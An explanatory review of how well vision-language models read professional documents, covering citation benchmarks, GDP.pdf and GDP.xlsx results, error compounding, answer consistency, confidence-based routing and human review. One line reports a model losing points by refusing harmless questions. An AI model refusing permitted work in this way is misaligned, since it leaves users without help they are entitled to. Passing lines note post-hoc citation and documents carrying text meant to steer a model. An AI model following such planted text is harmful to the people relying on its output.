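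De Grandis and colleagues also inspected 100 examples from Paper-VISA, an earlier data set of scientific pages. It was built by drawing a red box around one element of each page and having a VLM write a question and answer about that element. They found at least one of three faults in 33 examples. In 23, the question and answer did not match the box, so a model trained on them would learn to cite the wrong region. In 10, the answer was invented or wrong, and in 4, the question mentioned the red box, which the tested model never sees.

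DocAttriBench leaves out many facts that a document repeats. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checked 145 single-page questions from MMLongBench-Doc and found that DocAttriBench had kept 68% of those whose evidence appears once, but only 37% of those whose evidence is repeated. The omission matters most for financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had repeated evidence. A benchmark that accepts only one location for each fact will also mark some valid citations wrong. On another benchmark, MMDocRAG, 11.4% of the citations scored as wrong stated exactly the required fact.

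### Does the citation explain the answer?

A model may answer first and then look for a passage that fits. DocAttriBench shows that this is feasible, since Qwen3-VL-32B was slightly better at finding evidence for an answer it was given (46.8) than for its own (40.4).

This objection matters little to someone checking an invoice, because if the cited lines support the answer, the answer is right however the model reached it. But predicting how the model will handle the next invoice requires knowing what this answer depended on.

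One way to test this is to cover the cited region and ask again. Yuan and colleagues' EVICT system declines to answer if the response stays the same, since this suggests the model wasn't using the evidence. The test fails when the fact appears twice. Yuan and colleagues gave four models six pages containing both the marked evidence and a copy of it, and kept only the questions that each model had answered correctly.

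| Model | Still right with the marked evidence covered | Still right with all known copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Each row is based on only 25 to 32 questions, but the drops are large. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B had cited the marked evidence every time, EVICT would have rejected 86% of these correct answers. Some answers remained correct even in the last column because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

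Covering every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on it, but doesn't show which copy the model read. Inspecting the model's attention doesn't reliably show this either, because *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that VLMs often attend to the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer.

In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) edit the things in an image that the model's explanation mentions, instead of covering part of the image, and check whether the answer and explanation change accordingly. Their test uses ordinary images, but it would suit documents well. If a tester changed the toner's line total on the invoice from 288.00 to 298.00, a model that used that figure should answer 391.00. If a figure appears twice, the tester could change only one copy to find out which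 one the model reads.

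## Professional documents and processing without a human check

An office that lets a model process documents without a human check needs the whole result to be right, because one wrong detail can lead it to approve a claim that the policy excludes. GDP.pdf, a benchmark of professional documents, applies a similar standard, in that a response passes only if it meets every criterion. Its questions require several skills at once.

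### A hundred tasks from ten professions

The tasks come from finance, healthcare, law, research, engineering, construction, manufacturing, insurance, real estate and human resources, with ten from each. The documents include leases, floor plans, dosage tables and scanned deeds, and some questions require information that the file does not contain. Longer tasks were not reliably harder, and several of the hardest are one-line questions about a single table or figure.

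Garre and colleagues gave each model the question and the original PDF, without tools, and ran every task five times. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest strict pass rate of the 17 models, 30.7%, and Claude Fable 5 came second with 29.8%. Three models had rates of only 2%. GPT-6.1 Sol led Garre and colleagues' leaderboard in November with 35%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (34.2%) and Muse Wonder Full (33.2%). GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were not yet listed.

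With 100 tasks, a score near 35% has a standard error of up to 5 points. Repeating each task reduces the error from chance variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of tasks. The top nine models are within 7 points of one another, so their order is uncertain.

### Three confident wrong answers

One human resources task asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, in order. The model has to find a table that runs over several pages, keep its columns aligned and sort the companies by announcement date. A footnote changes Mastercard's date, which takes it out of the top five and moves another company up. Most models never used the footnote. A checker who looked up each company's date in the table would find it there and might well approve a list that wrongly included Mastercard.

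One insurance task involves a highway collision with a recreational vehicle that serves as someone's permanent home. The models had to decide whether two parts of a car policy apply, one for medical bills and one for injuries caused by an uninsured driver. They correctly identified the driver at fault and read the insuring agreement, which promises coverage, then granted the claim. Under the exclusions, however, a vehicle used as a residence doesn't count as an "uninsured motor vehicle", and medical payments don't cover injuries it causes. Better text recognition would not have helped, because the models read the insuring agreement correctly but never looked for the exclusions, which an insurance adjuster would have checked.

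In the third task, an automated report estimates a property's value from comparable sales, three of which are labeled "PENDING". The user asks whether those three would change the estimate. The label is in the registration date column, so it doesn't apply to the prices, which the estimate already includes. The right answer is that the report gives no reason to recalculate. In the first round of testing, every model took "PENDING" to mean that the prices were uncertain.

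Other wrong answers came from outside the document. When asked how to drill pipe made of a certain titanium alloy, every model recommended brad-point bits. That is reasonable general advice, but the document advises against using them for this job.

Models also misread pictures. In a hail-damage claim that Surge AI describes, they placed a house inside the storm's path although the map showed it outside, overlooked hail damage in the photographs, and presented these conclusions in a neatly formatted table.

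### Most criteria met, most tasks failed

The same responses look much better if each criterion counts separately. Surge AI published both scores for an early group of models.

| Model | Tasks passed | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 64.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2% | 51.0% |
| Nova 2 Pro | 2% | 40.0% |

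A response can meet nearly all of a task's criteria and still fail. The *GDP.pdf Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the test independently, gives an example about Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder. The task was to identify which subtypes are linked to mutations in a particular gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash named the right main subtype and correctly described its cause, inheritance and symptoms, which met 10 of the 11 criteria. It failed because it also listed a related genetic syndrome as a separate subtype.

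Some readers would call that a minor error, whereas including Mastercard in the list of five defeats the purpose of the question. Neither the strict pass rate nor the mean score accounts for how much harm a mistake could do.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports only the mean share of criteria met on GDP.pdf, which was 83.4% without tools and 85.5% when the model could crop images and run code. On Surge's leaderboard, the same model passed 24% of the tasks. The two tests differed somewhat, since Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and shortened oversized files instead of dropping them. Anthropic also fixed a bug that had cut off PDFs of more than 100 pages, and its models' scores rose significantly as a result, so part of an earlier gap came from the bug rather than from how well the models read.

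The same system card shows an even wider gap on long legal assignments from the company Harvey. Opus 5 met 93.7% of the criteria but completed only 23.6% of the assignments in full. The shortest assignments have 23 criteria and the median is 56. If the model had missed criteria independently, it would have passed about 23% of the shortest assignments and 3% of those with 56 criteria. Its errors must therefore have been concentrated in some of the assignments.

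### How far the scores apply to ordinary work

GDP.pdf contains only tasks that leading models had failed, so its pass rates understate how well models would do on everyday paperwork. If a tenth of an office's tasks were this hard, and a model got 35% of those and 99% of the rest right, it would get about 93% right overall. Nobody has measured the share of such hard tasks in a real office.

Garre and colleagues state this limitation. However, the July range of 2% to 30.7% does not show what a model can be relied on to get right every time, even on these tasks, although they present it that way. The score averages five runs, so a task that a model passes in three runs and fails in two still adds 60% of a pass.

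A strict score also amplifies marking errors. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria that responses met, a perfect response to a task with 11 criteria would fail about 10% of the time.

Surge sells to AI developers, so it gains from a test that their models fail. It also advertises that Anthropic cites its benchmarks. But all 100 tasks and their rubrics are public, and independent results are similar. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra passed 31% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%, each 3 to 4 points below Surge's figure. Gemini 4 Neon, which Surge does not list, scored highest in its tests at 33.4%. Epoch AI, a research group, also publishes GDP.pdf scores but copies them from Surge. The public tasks and independent results support the scoring, but they can't show whether Surge's choice of tasks is typical of the ten professions.

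### Spreadsheets and the missing rows

Agents with proper tools also fail most tasks in a companion test on spreadsheets. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) gave agents 70 requests from 13 professional fields, each with a complete workbook or data file. The agents had up to an hour per attempt and could run Python, recalculate the workbook and look at images extracted from it. A judge that could open the file checked the answers against a total of 791 criteria.

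Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.1%. The median across the 20 configurations was 19.3%. A program can read a spreadsheet's cells exactly, so few of these failures can come from blurred print or misread digits.

One request is for a table of tenancies whose discounts are about to end or whose leases can be ended early. Muse Spark 1.3 listed six, all correct, but left out three that qualify only because of a break clause. Those three are on a different tab, where a filter hides one of them. Nothing in the answer looks wrong, so a reader would have to search the workbook again to notice that a third of the list is missing.

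In another task, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main status sheet. A pending certification was acceptable only if a particular party was handling it, and Astra wrote that the workbook did not identify the party. Another tab did identify it, and only one of the products met the condition. A reader could easily take Astra's claim for an honest admission that the information was missing.

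Like GDP.pdf, this test is weighted towards hard cases, because each author began with a workflow in which leading models had failed. Garre and colleagues have kept 67 of the 70 tasks private, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the rubrics. The scores exclude attempts that timed out or ended in an error, and would be lower if those counted as failures.

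### How small errors add up

Routine forms are much easier than these tasks, but each contains many fields. If a model gets each field right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n fields right with probability

pⁿ.

At 99% accuracy per field, a form with 20 fields is entirely right 0.99²⁰ = 82% of the time.

| Accuracy per field | 5 fields | 20 fields | 50 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
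| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To get 99% of 20-field forms entirely right, the model would need an accuracy of about 99.95% per field.

Errors on real forms are seldom independent, because one bad scan can cause errors in many fields. Suppose an office processes 10,000 forms with 20 fields each, and 1% of the fields, or 2,000, are wrong. If each error is on a different form, 2,000 forms have a mistake and 80% are entirely right. If the errors are concentrated on forms where every field is wrong, only 100 forms are affected and 99% are entirely right. The estimate of 82%, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst case. An office that knows only its accuracy per field can't tell how many forms are entirely right, so it has to count those as well.

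### Asking the same question again

Accuracy on a single attempt also doesn't show how often a model changes its answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names, colours or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

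The strictest score estimates how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers in total. If a model answers one version correctly c times out of six, the chance that four attempts picked at random are all correct is C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4), where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the correct answers. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-attempt accuracy of 83%, but it scores 5 ÷ 15 = 33% for that version. The score for the family is the product of the results for the four versions.

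| Model | Single attempt | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, vision families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by less than 7 points on single attempts but by 29 points when every answer had to be right. About 4 points of that gap came from Opus refusing to answer harmless questions.

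On average, about half of the lost consistency came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. An office could catch many errors of the second kind by running each document twice and comparing the results, but this would miss errors of the first kind whenever the model repeats the same wrong answer. More reasoning helps little with vision questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its strict score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision questions.

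Many of the mistakes would be hard to spot. In 40% of failures, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Failure on one version of a question was also a weak predictor of failure on the other three. For the top 12 models, the strict scores were only 2 to 8 points higher than they would be if failures on the four versions were independent. A firm that has tested a model on one invoice layout therefore has limited evidence of how it will perform on the next supplier's layout.

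These rates also come from selected questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Only 18 of the 136 families are about reading text or charts in images. People working without a calculator got 90.8% of the original questions right, a lower rate than the leading models achieved on a single attempt.

### Routing by confidence

A business can accept documents automatically when the system's confidence is above a threshold and have a person check the rest. Coverage is the share of documents accepted automatically, and the error rate is the share of those that the system got wrong. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, and it also reduces the error rate if the system tends to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

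The office has to measure the error rate on the accepted documents, because nobody would otherwise look at them again. If a check of 300 randomly chosen accepted documents finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1% (at 95% confidence). To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the office would have to check about 3,000 without finding an error.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a strict rule for setting the threshold. The business fixes its limits on errors and on the number of documents its staff can review. If no threshold meets both, the system does not qualify for automatic processing, and nobody may loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors. The proposal is theoretical, but experiments in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) show why it matters. One method's threshold for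 97% accuracy gave only 94.2% on new data, so the error rate was nearly twice what was intended. The best method met its targets on new data and could accept 62.1% of answers at a target of 95%.

Results on financial documents are more modest. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) measured what share of extracted fields a system could approve while keeping errors among the approved fields to 10% or less. With simple confidence measures, it could approve between 0.1% and 7% of the fields. A method that combined several signals raised this to between 39% and 71%, and to 49% on a collection of real invoices. But a 10% error rate is too high for payments. If a system approved ten fields on an invoice at that rate, and the errors were independent, all ten would be right only 35% of the time.

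*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports that sending the least certain 20% of extractions to people raises the accuracy of the rest from 73.3% to 99.1%, but these figures can't describe the same set of extractions. If 73.3 out of 100 are right, removing 20 wrong ones would leave at most 73.3 right out of 80, or 91.6%. The paper is more useful on why confidence misleads. A model given garbled text can assign high confidence to what that text says, so a system should also take into account how legible the original was.

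Checking legibility would not have caught the errors with the insurance exclusion or the "PENDING" column, because the print was clear and the model misunderstood the document. A document may also contain text meant to steer the model, and high confidence does not protect against this.

### Land records, grant applications and medical reports

*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) gives the clearest example from a working system, a model used in public administration to draft digital records from handwritten pages. A page passes the confidence rule only if the model's confidence is at least 0.99 for every field. In tests, 2,702 pages passed, of which 19 (0.7%) were wrong. Of all wrong pages, 97.2% went to full review. Accuracy varied between villages. A lower threshold that had reached 99% accuracy on earlier pages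 reached 98.7% on the test pages.

Even with this system, staff review every draft, and the confidence rule determines only how thoroughly. The rule helps little with owners' details, since only 0.6% of those pages passed. The draft still saves staff from typing the names.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) examined about 7,000 checks that a language model made on 200 applications and found that 76% needed no human intervention. That figure includes mistakes that a reviewer would recognise at once, such as a misplaced digit, so it is not an accuracy rate. The office also could not skip 76% of the work, because the study identified the other 24%, about eight checks per application, only after someone had looked at the results.

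Accuracy also depends on the type of field. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared a language model with people at extracting data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but only 77.3% of categories, which often depended on a negation or on what the doctor meant. The paper suggests checking dates and numbers by rule and having a person verify every category. A rule can catch an impossible date or a missing unit, but it would miss a wrong measurement within the normal range.

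### What reviewers miss

Human review helps only to the extent that people notice the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted mistakes in patient messages drafted by AI. The physicians who reviewed the messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the mistakes, and they missed false statements about as often as omissions. *One note in three* (2026) describes a company's study of AI-written medical notes in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of cases, while the company's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of the automated reviewer's findings may have been false alarms, and the company had an interest in showing a large difference.

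Neither study involved invoices or forms, where a reviewer can compare each value with the page. But suppose 50 of 1,000 invoices are wrong. The system accepts 700, including 7 wrong ones, and sends the other 300, including 43 wrong ones, to staff. If staff did as badly as the people in those studies, most of the remaining errors would be in the invoices they had checked.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Wrong among accepted | Wrong after review | Total wrong |
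|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 7 | 29 | 36 |
| 90% | 7 | 4 | 11 |

If reviewers are unreliable, a stricter threshold for skipping review would mostly move errors from the unchecked output to the reviewed output. The business would do better to improve the review, which requires measuring it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends recording how many known machine errors reviewers accept, how many correct values they make wrong, and how long they take.

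People tend to trust a machine's suggestions, which is called automation bias. *FlowExtract* (2026), a study of maintenance flowcharts, argues that extraction software should therefore leave out uncertain results, because people find it easier to fill a gap than to spot a plausible error. The paper doesn't test this claim, and the missing tenancies are a reason for caution, because a reviewer can see and fill a blank field on a form but can't see from a list that three rows are missing.

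A second model used as a reviewer can also miss errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put errors into a table of data from published studies and asked a language model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed two swapped columns and two swapped rows, and cited page numbers as the source of the misplaced entries. Newer models may do better, but omissions remain difficult to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tried five kinds of remedy for LLM judges that overlook missing facts in clinical notes, and none made the judges reliable enough to use on individual notes.

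Checking a draft against separate information can catch errors that no one would notice from the draft alone. For the Bengali land records, staff compare the owners' names with national identity records. An accounts office could compare an invoice with the purchase order and delivery note, which would expose a wrong amount or an undelivered item even if the model had reported it with full confidence.
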